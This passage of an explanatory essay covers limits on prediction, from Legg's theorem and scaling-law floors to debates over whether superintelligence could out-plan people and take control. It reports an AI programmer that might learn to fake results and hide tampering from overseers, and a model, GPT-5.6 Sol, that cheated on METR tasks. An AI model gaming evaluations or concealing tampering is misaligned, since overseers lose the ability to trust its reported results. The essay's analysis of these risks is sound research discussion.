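Legg also showed that a complexity of about n is enough. Let h be the number of programs up to n bits long that produce output forever. A predictor with h stored in its code can run all programs up to n bits long in parallel, wait until h of them have produced enough symbols, and predict the next symbol using one that matches the observations. Eventually only the h endless programs can produce strings that long, and the predictor stops making mistakes. Since h is less than 2^(n+1), storing it takes about n + 2 log₂ n bits. For n = 1,000, that is roughly 1,020 bits plus some fixed instructions.

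This complexity differs from file size. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone and stored megabytes of what it learned. A short training program can regenerate those megabytes, so their Kolmogorov complexity is small. But no program much shorter than n bits can produce the information in h.

### What nobody can prove about a strong predictor

The theorem has a corollary related to Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Suppose mathematicians could prove, for some large n, that a particular program learns every sequence up to complexity n. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one showing that some program learns all these sequences, and output that program.

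The search program consists of fixed instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write, or 20 bits if n is a million. But the predictor it outputs would then have a complexity of about a million bits, and a short program cannot produce an object that complex. So no such proof exists, even though the predictors exist. Legg estimates that, for reasonable axioms and programming languages, there are no such proofs once n exceeds around 1,000 bits, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

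A predictor could exist even though the corollary rules out a certificate for it. That certificate would be an extremely strong guarantee, since it would cover every sequence up to a given complexity. Engineers who train a language model have no such guarantee and test the model to find out what it can do.

### Buying simplicity with running time

Legg examined one way around the theorem, considering only sequences that a program can compute reasonably quickly. Suppose that, for each sequence, some program produces the first n symbols in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. A single short predictor can then learn all such sequences, however complex they are. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program up to n bits long for 2^(n+1) steps each, discards those whose output does not match, and uses the first remaining program in a fixed order to predict the next symbol. It eventually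 settles on a correct program and makes no more mistakes.

This does not contradict the theorem. The short predictor still has an opposite sequence, but computing that sequence means running the predictor, which takes longer than the limit allows.

To predict the next symbol after n symbols, the predictor runs almost 2^(n+1) programs for 2^(n+1) steps each, or about 2^(2n+2) steps in total. After 50 symbols, that is about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second about 160,000 years. If the shortest program for a sequence is 1,000 bits long, the predictor does not run it until after 1,000 symbols, and by then each prediction takes more than 10⁶⁰⁰ steps.

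A predictor with unlimited time needs to be complex only to predict sequences that Legg calls practically impossible to compute. For any environment that a computer could simulate at a tolerable speed, a short predictor exists, but it is too slow to use.

The limit returns when complexity includes running time, because Legg notes that the theorem also holds for measures that count both running time and program length. Flipping a bit takes almost no time, so a sequence that is always the opposite of the predictor's guesses takes hardly longer to compute than the guesses themselves. A predictor can have a shorter program if it searches, or run faster if it stores more knowledge, but it cannot be both short and fast and still learn every sequence up to a high level of such a measure.

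### Randomness from a short program

Modern cryptography depends on environments that are simple to produce but infeasible to predict. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. By definition, no test that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length) can distinguish the string from true coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. Nobody has proved that such generators exist.

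Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output has only 128 bits of entropy, because the seed determines all of it. A learner with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, find the one that matches the start of the string, and predict the rest perfectly. A learner with realistic resources has a loss of about one bit per symbol, never improves, and cannot tell this avoidable loss from unavoidable loss. Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time learners, the output has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, their measure of the structure that a learner with limited time can extract.

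Their experiments with cellular automata show that equally simple rules can behave very differently. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells that switch on or off according to their own state and that of their two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. The researchers trained language models to predict the row 48 steps after a random start. With rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon predicted perfectly. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, the loss kept falling as training continued, because the models kept learning structure that improved their predictions.

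In another test, the researchers hid some of the starting cells of a rule 30 automaton and trained a model to predict the row four steps later. The loss eventually fell to one bit per hidden cell, the lowest possible. But the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model were trying every combination of their values.

### When a learner needs more than the rules

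Rule 54 also gives a reason for predictors to be complex that does not depend on Legg's impossibly slow sequences. As in the Game of Life, a model without enough computing power to apply the rule step by step has to learn the moving patterns instead, which takes more code. As Finzi and colleagues gave their models more computing power, the amount of structure in the best model first rose. It then dropped abruptly when the best model became one that worked through the intermediate steps, probably because that model had learned the short rule.

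A predictor may also need abilities that the source of its data never used. A novelist can choose the murderer first and then add the clues, but a reader trying to predict the murderer has to reason backwards from those clues. Finzi and colleagues tested a simple case of this with random sequences in which the next symbol depended only on the current one. They gave a model some of the probabilities and left it to estimate the others from the sequence. The model learned to do this, although the program that generated the data never had to, because it already had all the probabilities.

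The theory behind these experiments is less complete. Assuming that suitable cryptographic functions exist, the researchers prove that some data contain an amount of learnable structure that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is a very slow rate. Their evidence for larger amounts comes from measurements of neural networks, and a better program might need less structure. In real data, they measured more learnable structure in web text than in chess games or small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable to the models.

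### A learner smaller than its world

Memory can limit a learner even when it has plenty of time. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's capacity as the most information its internal state can hold about everything it has observed. The agent's error is the average relative entropy between the best forecast from the full history and the best forecast from its internal state. This error is the agent's headroom, because it excludes the environment's entropy.

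An environment is k-complex if the smallest possible error at capacity c falls in proportion to 1/c^k. When k is 1, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times the capacity, however small the error already is. In many textbook problems, the error instead falls exponentially with capacity, so adding more soon makes little difference.

The error has two sources, which the researchers call forgetting and implasticity. An agent forgets when it discards information that would have helped it predict the future. Implasticity is its failure to store useful information from the latest observation. An agent that froze its memory would stop forgetting but would store nothing new. An environment with fixed rules can therefore seem to keep changing to a small agent, because the agent keeps encountering things it has forgotten and has to learn them again.

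For example, Kumar and colleagues trained networks to predict rule 110, a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation if its row is infinitely long. Their version had 32 cells, and only 16 were visible to the network. The hidden cells kept affecting the visible ones. Doubling the network's size roughly halved the error for predictions many steps ahead. Some networks gradually lost the ability to learn.

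This supports the idea that a bigger learner can keep doing better in a big world, but only in a toy setting. The paper measures capacity by the network's depth and width, not by how much information it remembered. It also proposes k-complexity as a requirement for good test environments, but doesn't measure whether the real world meets that requirement. The best evidence that the real world might meet it comes from language models, which inspired the definition.

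### Do language models have a floor?

A language model's log loss falls smoothly as its developers add parameters and training text. Researchers often describe the curve with the Chinchilla formula, named after a 2022 model:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and leave E. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) interprets E in the usual way, as the entropy of natural text, which no model's loss could fall below.

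The latest estimate, in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), puts E, the floor on loss, at 0.317 nats (about 0.46 bits) per byte of recent text. The best model compared, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334 nats per byte. If this estimate is right, only about 5% of that loss can be removed. But the paper cautions that measured losses are not estimates of the text's entropy, and it tests several other values of E because its results depend on the choice.

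Researchers have fairly good evidence for a constant term in the loss over the range they have measured. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that formulas without this term fit the curves much less well and greatly underestimate how fast the rest of the loss falls. The constant's value is far less certain. When *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on code, the Chinchilla formula gave a substantial constant and the Farseer formula gave one close to zero.

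The paper argues for the lower figure because almost every long stretch of code occurs only once in the data, so the text before each symbol seems to determine it completely. This argument is weak because a long record of coin tosses also contains almost no long stretches that repeat, even though each toss is random.

A better reason to doubt that E is a fixed property of language comes from *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), which reports that uncertainty about the next piece of text keeps falling as the context gets longer. It also reports the same rate of decline for different kinds of model. This agrees with Scheibner and colleagues' long-context results. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates the floor into a part that extra context can remove and a part that it cannot. Bigger models and more training text leave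 both parts unchanged.

A fitted floor also does not distinguish true randomness from structure that would take too much computation to predict. If a web page contains the output of a pseudorandom generator, those characters raise the apparent floor for every practical model, even though a short program produced them. E is best read as an estimate of where models built in one way, with one kind of context, would stop improving.

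### What a capable agent must know

So far the learners have only had to predict. For agents that also act, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent cannot achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals that take many steps by learning which actions work without learning why.

The environment has a finite number of states. The agent sees the current state and chooses an action, and the probability of each next state depends only on that state and action. These probabilities never change, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent has at least two actions. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate is at most δ, meaning that its probability of achieving any given goal is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible for that goal.

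The proof extracts a world model from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We ask the agent to choose between two goals, that the door opens at most r times in a long series of presses or that it opens more than r times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. We repeat the question with different values of r, and the value at which the agent changes its answer shows how often it acts as if the door will open.

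If the true probability of a transition is P, the estimate from this procedure is off by at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The table shows the largest possible error when P is a half.

| Subgoals in the longest goals | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals, except when it comes to rare events. With 101 subgoals and a 10% failure rate, the possible error for a one-in-a-thousand transition is almost five in a thousand, so the agent may know almost nothing about how likely that transition is. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything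 about the transition probabilities.

In a test of the method on an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed some goals completely. This violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Richens and colleagues infer from the theorem that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. They conclude that agents with this kind of guarantee are effectively limited to domains where learning the dynamics and planning far ahead are feasible. In other domains, an agent would have to learn as it went along, no faster than the environment responded.

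The limit is on what an agent can learn, which is separate from how random its environment is. The theorem compares the agent with the best possible agent, and both would guess a fair coin's flips wrong equally often. An agent that knows the coin is fair has a perfect model of it. So chaos keeps an agent from meeting the standard only if it keeps the agent from learning the right probabilities.

The theorem also doesn't show that an agent's model must be complex, because a short program can accurately model an environment governed by a few rules. The theorem covers only environments that the agent observes completely, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. An agent without an accurate model isn't guaranteed to succeed across the whole range of goals, but it could still succeed at many of them, especially if it can choose which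 to pursue.

### Free lunches in a structured world

The usual objection to worst-case theorems is that real environments aren't designed to make predictors fail. The oldest such dispute is over the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning algorithms perform equally well when we average their performance over all possible problems.

Suppose a learner has to label ten pictures as cats or dogs and has seen the correct labels for nine. If every way of labelling the ten is equally likely, the last picture is still as likely to be a cat as a dog, so any guess is right half the time. With ten possible labels instead of two, any guess would be right 10% of the time.

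Lattimore and Hutter object to the assumption that every labelling is equally likely. If it were true, a thousand years of blue skies would be no evidence about the colour of the sky tomorrow. Almost all the problems being averaged over are also pure noise, since fewer than one string in a million can be compressed by 20 bits or more. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) found that real datasets are highly compressible, and that neural networks favour simple patterns even before training.

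If simpler problems are more likely, as they are under Solomonoff's weights, some algorithms beat chance. Lattimore and Hutter prove this, but call their result extremely weak. It shows only that an algorithm can do slightly better than chance after seeing all but a few of the answers. They also give an algorithm that does well on all structured problems if it has good training data, though no computer could run it exactly.

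This reply works less well against Legg's theorem. The problems that lower the no-free-lunch average are mostly noise, while Legg's opposite sequences are structured and barely more complex than the predictors that fail on them, so a preference for simplicity does not exclude them. The majority rule, for example, fails on a sequence that alternates, as many real processes do. A sophisticated predictor is safer because its opposite sequence depends on the details of the predictor's program and is unlikely to arise by accident, though rivals who study the predictor could produce one on purpose.

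Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measure how far the worst case can differ from the average. They consider a predictor whose total expected log loss, averaged over environments using Solomonoff's weights, is at most η bits higher than that of Solomonoff's predictor. Its extra squared error is at most about 0.7η under the same average, but can be on the order of η × 2^K in a single environment of complexity K.

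The gap arises because a predictor can do badly in a rare case without much effect on its average loss. Suppose an environment always begins with a string that has a one-in-a-million chance under the average forecast. If a predictor made its next thousand forecasts 50/50 after that string, its expected loss would rise by only about 0.001 bits, but it would make those thousand blind guesses every time it faced that environment.

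Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, but can still do badly in unusual environments. They suggest adding more examples of rare but important tasks to the training data. If such tasks make up a fraction λ of the training data, the penalty for imperfect training is of the order of η/λ, however rare the tasks were before. The added examples help only in the rare environments developers thought to include.

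## The view that intelligence pays less at long horizons

A learner that knows its environment well may still gain little from extra intelligence if the outcomes it cares about are far off. In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman used this idea to argue against the fear that an AI system could take over the world by out-planning everyone else. They expected AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. They also accepted, for the sake of argument, that someone could build a system that pursues plans over years, but they doubted that it would have much of an advantage at long-term planning.

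In this view, a long-term goal is one that requires planning over long periods, amid great complexity and many other agents. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal even if it takes months, because engineers can judge the design on its merits before anyone builds it. A national economic strategy is long-term because nobody can assess it with confidence until a government has carried it out.

### Where extra skill pays most

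Barak and Edelman suggest that a sophisticated forecaster's advantage over a crude one grows with lead time at first, because events further ahead are both more uncertain and harder to analyse. At some point the prediction error reaches a plateau, where a simple rule of thumb does as well as any model. They claim only that small differences matter and that many people, each hard to predict, affect one another, not that economies or societies are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

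The psychologist Philip Tetlock advises forecasters to skip both "clocklike" questions, which simple rules answer well, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can answer. Effort helps most on the questions in between.

A small model shows the same pattern. Suppose a quantity fluctuates around a long-run average. Each day it keeps 90% of its distance from that average, and then a random shock moves it. One rule predicts that the quantity will stay where it is today, and another always predicts the average. The best possible forecast is the average plus today's distance from it, multiplied by 0.9 for each day ahead. The table gives the expected squared error of each forecast as a share of the quantity's variance.

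| Days ahead | "Same as today" | Long-run average | Best possible forecast | Gain over the better simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 14 | 1.54 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 1.92 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The gain peaks at about a week because the influence of this quantity's past fades quickly. If it kept 99% of its distance each day, the peak would come after about 69 days. A "long horizon" therefore has no fixed length. AI Impacts similarly says that the argument's time horizon should take into account how chaotic or complex the system is.

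AI Impacts also notes that predicting as well as possible at long horizons doesn't necessarily take less skill, because good rules of thumb can be difficult to find and use. The benefit of adding more intelligence does fall, though. In the model above, a forecaster still has to learn the long-run average. Successive days resemble each other, so a year of daily records gives only about as much information about that average as 19 independent observations. Relying on that one year would add about 0.05 to the squared error, far more than the 0.002 by which the best forecast a month ahead improves on the long-run average.

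### The adviser and the executive

Barak and Edelman compare two ways a company might use AI. In one, an AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and suggests some of its own, but managers make the choice. The adviser has to explain how each suggestion would improve something the managers can measure. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers could then check whether market share rose.

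An AI chief executive would choose a whole strategy. There would be no short explanation of why it was good, and the company would benefit only if it kept following the strategy. Similarly, when a chess program sacrifices its queen, the only justification may be an enormous tree of moves and replies that no person could check. The board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do so, since people disagree even about how well human executives perform.

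Barak and Edelman also doubt that strategies of this kind would work outside games. If a plan needs 20 independent predictions to come true and each has a 90% chance, the plan has only a 12% chance of working. But an AI executive could instead take measurable steps and revise them, as human executives do, and might still choose better steps than they would. Barak and Edelman say that nothing in deep learning at the time supported the idea that it would have superhuman intuition.

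A human chess champion plays the machine alone, but people in a real conflict would use every tool they had, including AI. Barak and Edelman therefore imagine a contest between a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and a company run entirely by AI. Humanity would lose control only if powerful AI systems with long-term goals were so much more useful in several key areas that people restricted to short-term AI could not keep up. Barak and Edelman think people might prevent this by using short-term AI to write software with mathematically proven security, or by extracting useful short-term parts from long-term systems.

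Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and chess programs beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but that major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped once programs no longer needed a human partner. They argue that people would keep contributing in business or politics because those settings are much less predictable than chess. Their argument therefore requires that the limit on how well anyone can do at strategy is low, and that people are already close to it.

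A reader of the essay objected that an AI system needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a large advantage, so the argument holds only if no such strategy exists. Another critic questioned whether short-term tools would stay on the human side. If a company rewards an AI programmer for good results in the first hour after release, the system might learn to fake those results. If the company discovers some of the fakes months later and trains against them, it may produce a system that avoids only the tampering people would eventually notice, and to do that the system must look further ahead. Barak replied that companies could give separate systems separate jobs, such as writing code and testing it, and judge each change by a concrete measure such as how fast a website loads.

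### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from Sweden, where Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, matched occupations with the results of military enlistment tests. Nearly all men born between 1951 and 1980 took the tests at 18 or 19. The cognitive test measured problem solving and verbal, numerical, spatial and technical ability on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is average and each point is half a standard deviation. Psychologists also interviewed the men who scored at least 5 and rated their potential as leaders. These are the averages for 2011:

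| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 | 513 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
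| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |

Barak and Edelman treat executives and politicians as the people who make longer-horizon decisions. If processing information quickly were the key to leading a company or country, they argue, leaders would score in the top 0.1% on tests of that ability, about three standard deviations above the mean. Executives of large firms average only about 0.85 standard deviations above it.

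The differences between occupations are modest. Doctors outscore the executives of large firms by about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly five IQ points. The average for politicians also depends on the years included. When Dal Bó and colleagues pool the elections from 1991 to 2010, members of parliament average 6.7, the same as the large-firm executives in the table.

The table also probably doesn't sort jobs by horizon. One reader of the essay pointed out that mathematicians and scientists pursue programmes lasting decades, while many companies plan for the next quarter and many politicians for the next election. Within each career, scores rise with responsibility, from 5.8 for executives of the smallest firms to 6.7 for those of the largest, and from 5.5 for unelected council candidates to 6.4 for members of parliament. If running a bigger organisation means planning over a longer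 horizon, this pattern is the opposite of what the argument implies.

The scores also reflect who gets a job, which is different from how much intelligence helps someone do it. Medical schools choose students largely for academic ability, while companies want several qualities. AI Impacts notes that a trade-off between intelligence and something like charisma would explain the Swedish figures. Suppose companies hired only from the top 0.1% on the sum of four unrelated, equally weighted traits. Their executives would average only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, even though all four affected who was hired.

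*Are CEOs born leaders?*, a larger study of the same enlistment tests by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, supports this explanation. It covered 1.3 million men, of whom about 26,000 ran companies between 2004 and 2010. The median executive of a large company scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% in noncognitive ability, which covers traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. When the researchers weighted the two abilities and height by how well each predicted who became a chief executive, noncognitive ability received 58% of the weight and cognitive ability 31%.

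Some of their results support Barak and Edelman's view. Men in lower management with a better mix of traits than the median large-company executive outnumbered large-company executives by more than 100 to one. The three traits explained only about a tenth of these executives' extra pay, and even less of the differences in how executives ran their companies. But executives with higher scores tended to earn more and run larger companies, and both relationships were roughly linear, with no sign of a plateau within the human range. Pay and company size are, however, imperfect measures of how well somebody plans.

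These results provide little evidence about a machine far outside that range. The men in the study differed by a few standard deviations on the enlistment test, but all of them read at human speed and could follow only a few matters at a time. A system that read every document in a company might make better decisions because of abilities the test didn't measure.

### The same argument applied to forecasting

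Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They think forecasts of these events have a large irreducible error, and that good human forecasters are already close to it. They make a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

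Barak and Edelman, like Narayanan and Kapoor, think that people owe their power mainly to technology and shared knowledge. Barak and Edelman point out that humans increased the world's economic output about 10,000-fold with roughly the brains of their hunter-gatherer ancestors, and that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later, not because he was smarter. On forecasting, however, Barak and Edelman expect sophisticated forecasters to have a large advantage at medium time horizons, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect little advantage over the best human teams on a whole class of questions.

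That stronger claim needs evidence about how much room people have to improve, because a large irreducible error does not show that they have nearly reached it. In the model above, the best forecast a week ahead leaves 77% of the variance unexplained but is still much better than either simple rule. The case for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore rests on how human and AI forecasters compare on real questions. AI Impacts makes a similar objection to Barak and Edelman, whose argument suggests that the difference in skill is smaller than one might expect but does not show that it is close to zero, and even a small difference can matter in a competition.

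### Reinforcement learning since 2022

Part of Barak and Edelman's case concerned how developers train AI. In 2022 they wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, had worked well only in games and other simple settings, and that most of the exciting progress came from other methods.

They also gave a mathematical reason to expect trouble with long tasks. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end, and every step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It reaches the end of a 100-step task 37% of the time, but completes a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. The useful training signal therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Chess and Go avoid much of this difficulty because they have few legal moves and a program can return to an earlier position and try again.

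The premise about games is out of date. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers. Reinforcement learning remains harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

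The best-known measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A 50% time horizon of four hours means that an AI agent has an estimated one-in-two chance of completing tasks that would take a human expert four hours (Ballerano, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?*). The agent itself may take much more or less time. GPT-3.5, released in March 2022, had a 50% horizon of 36 seconds. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 14.5 hours, though its 80% horizon was only about an hour.

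These figures became less reliable as models improved. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of them take people 16 hours or more. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it ignored them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

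In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 4,000 times GPT-3.5's 36 seconds. At that doubling rate, it would take about 20 months for agents to reach tasks that take a person a working year.

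In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes such extrapolations. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work. At OpenAI, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Naam attributes the gap partly to tests that favour tidy tasks with clear answers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

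Agents have still learned tasks with many steps, despite the exponential loss of signal. Barak and Edelman's calculation assumes that an agent can never recover from a dead end, but an agent that notices a mistake can often go back and fix it. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and fixes 99% of those mistakes, its chance of leaving one unfixed is 0.01% per step, and it completes a 1,000-step task about 90% of the time.

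Their expectation that AI would be strongest where people can evaluate the work has held up better. On the tasks in METR's update that depend on judgment, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kapoor told reporters that this was no surprise. But these results do not show that intelligence stops helping at long horizons. People do the same tasks better, so the models have room to improve, and they may be held back because they are hard to train without quick feedback.

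### Long tasks and distant forecasts

METR's horizon measures how much human work a task contains, which can be very different from a forecast's lead time, the time until the outcome is known. Rewriting a large program may take an expert a week, yet the programmer rarely has to predict anything beyond the result of the next test. A forecast of an election three years away may take only an hour to write.

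While rewriting the code, the agent keeps getting new information. It can run it, read the error message and restore an earlier version, so uncertainty about one step does not have to carry over to the next. Someone forecasting the election three years ahead also gets new information as time passes, but it cannot improve the forecast already made. Spending another week on the forecast before making it would still leave most of the events that affect the result in the future.

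An agent that can work for longer could still make better forecasts. It could spend the week collecting records, comparing similar elections and testing several models, which would bring it closer to the ceiling. Beyond some point, which depends on the question, further work would help less and less.

Training on short tasks doesn't necessarily limit a system to short-term knowledge. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, but that text includes histories of wars, companies and careers. One critic of the essay argued that such models already have a reasonable understanding of how the world changes over long periods, and that this understanding would keep improving without longer training tasks.

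Running a company combines long tasks with distant forecasts. Much of the work gives quick feedback, but a decision to build a factory may take years to pay off, and the company cannot go back and try the alternative. A model that did better on METR's tasks would help more with the work that gives quick feedback, but its results would not show how much intelligence improves decisions like building the factory. Barak and Edelman called for experiments that add noise and unpredictability to reinforcement learning and compare models of different complexity. If they are right, the advantage of the more complex models should shrink as the noise increases.

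## The view that agents can act well without predicting far

People cope with weather they cannot predict by building roofs, drains and reservoirs, which work no matter which days are wet. Supporters of this view think that capable agents can handle most unpredictable things in a similar way, so limits on prediction do not determine how much an agent can achieve. They have argued this mainly in reply to Heninger and Johnson, who argued that the limits of prediction also limit superintelligence.

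### An argument that would rule people out too

In simplified form, the chaos argument is that reaching goals takes planning, planning takes prediction, and chaotic systems are both common and unpredictable, so no superintelligence could achieve very much by planning. One objection is that the same reasoning applies equally to people, who have nevertheless travelled to the Moon and learned to survive in Antarctica.

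The objection defeats the simplified argument, because reasoning that leads to a false conclusion about people must contain a mistake. The mistake is to assume that planning requires predicting the chaotic parts of the world. For example, engineers did not have to aim the Moon rockets perfectly at launch, because crews could measure their course and correct it on the way.

Heninger and Johnson's actual position is harder to refute by listing human achievements. They claim that particular tasks have low ceilings and accept that others leave plenty of room for improvement. Their claim implies a general limit on superintelligence only if people already do about as well as any agent could at the tasks that make an agent powerful, and human achievements are compatible with that premise.

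### Regularities nobody has found yet

The extra premise implies that people have already found most of the world's useful regularities, and that what remains is unpredictable and beyond control. Critics of the chaos argument reply that nobody has shown this and that it would be very hard to prove. A proof would have to allow for the progress people still expect to make, and rule out every way of avoiding a chaotic system or making it more manageable.

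This reply shifts the burden of proof, but a lack of proof that the regularities are nearly used up is not evidence that many remain. Kaj Sotala offers some evidence in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). Weather forecasters had almost no objective signs to go on and relied mostly on guesswork until meteorological theory showed them what to measure, though the atmosphere remained just as chaotic. Sotala also cites software that used people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. How predictable a field seems therefore depends partly on the predictor's knowledge and tools.

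But past discoveries do not show how much is left to find in any particular field. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, ask what the 20th century would have been like if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Politics would have been very different, but no one in 1870 could have used a theory of politics to predict how those eggs would turn out.

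### Far from omniscient, far above people

Sotala was responding to the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who had argued that uncertainty builds up until more computing power no longer improves a forecast, and that this limits how intelligent any decision can be. Sotala accepts that the limits are real but sees no reason to think people are close to them.

Part of Sotala's case comes from research on how experts think. Experts recognise familiar patterns, and in unfamiliar situations they imagine step by step what might happen. These mental simulations seem to include only about three causes and six steps. One professor used just inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict, fairly accurately, how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Unemployment rose more slowly than the professor expected because the government was less ruthless about closing unproductive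 plants. A machine could build a much larger model and add the missing cause after seeing the error.

Sotala also points to a forecasting tournament in which the best forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably did not consider far more factors than everyone else. This suggests that a large gain in accuracy may not require an exponentially larger model.

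These comparisons show that most people are well below the ceiling, but not how far below it the best people are. Sotala's account of expertise also suggests a limit on machines, because skill develops only with good feedback. Weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right, but intelligence analysts may never find out. More working memory would not provide that feedback, and without it a larger model has more parts that could be wrong.

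A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that an AI system could be far more capable than humanity without being omniscient. The commenter imagined a system that would match the behaviour of 10 trillion unusually clever and conscientious people, all working together at 100 times human speed and operating trillions of robot bodies, but could not predict a fair coin toss better than anyone else.

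The example shows that an agent could greatly outperform people without being better at predicting any single event. It leaves open whether anyone could build such a system and which tasks would benefit most from numbers and speed. If researchers have to watch a crop grow or a patient recover, thinking 100 times faster does not bring the result any sooner.

### Holding a chaotic system in place

The mathematician John von Neumann hoped that computers would let people predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled this wording from a talk around 1950 about the weather, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*. Nobody has steered the weather this way, but researchers have steered simpler chaotic systems.

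*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to control a chaotic system without predicting it far ahead. Such a system typically contains infinitely many repeating motions that it could follow forever if nothing disturbed it. All of them are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, so the system passes near them without staying. A controller picks one of these motions, waits until the system comes close to it, and then keeps making small adjustments to hold the system there.

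The logistic map, a simple model of population growth, shows how this works. Each step turns the current state x, a number between 0 and 1, into

next x = r x(1 − x).

With r = 3.9 the map is chaotic. It has a fixed point at x* = 1 − 1/r ≈ 0.7436, where the next state equals the current one. If the state is a distance e above the fixed point, substituting x* + e into the formula gives

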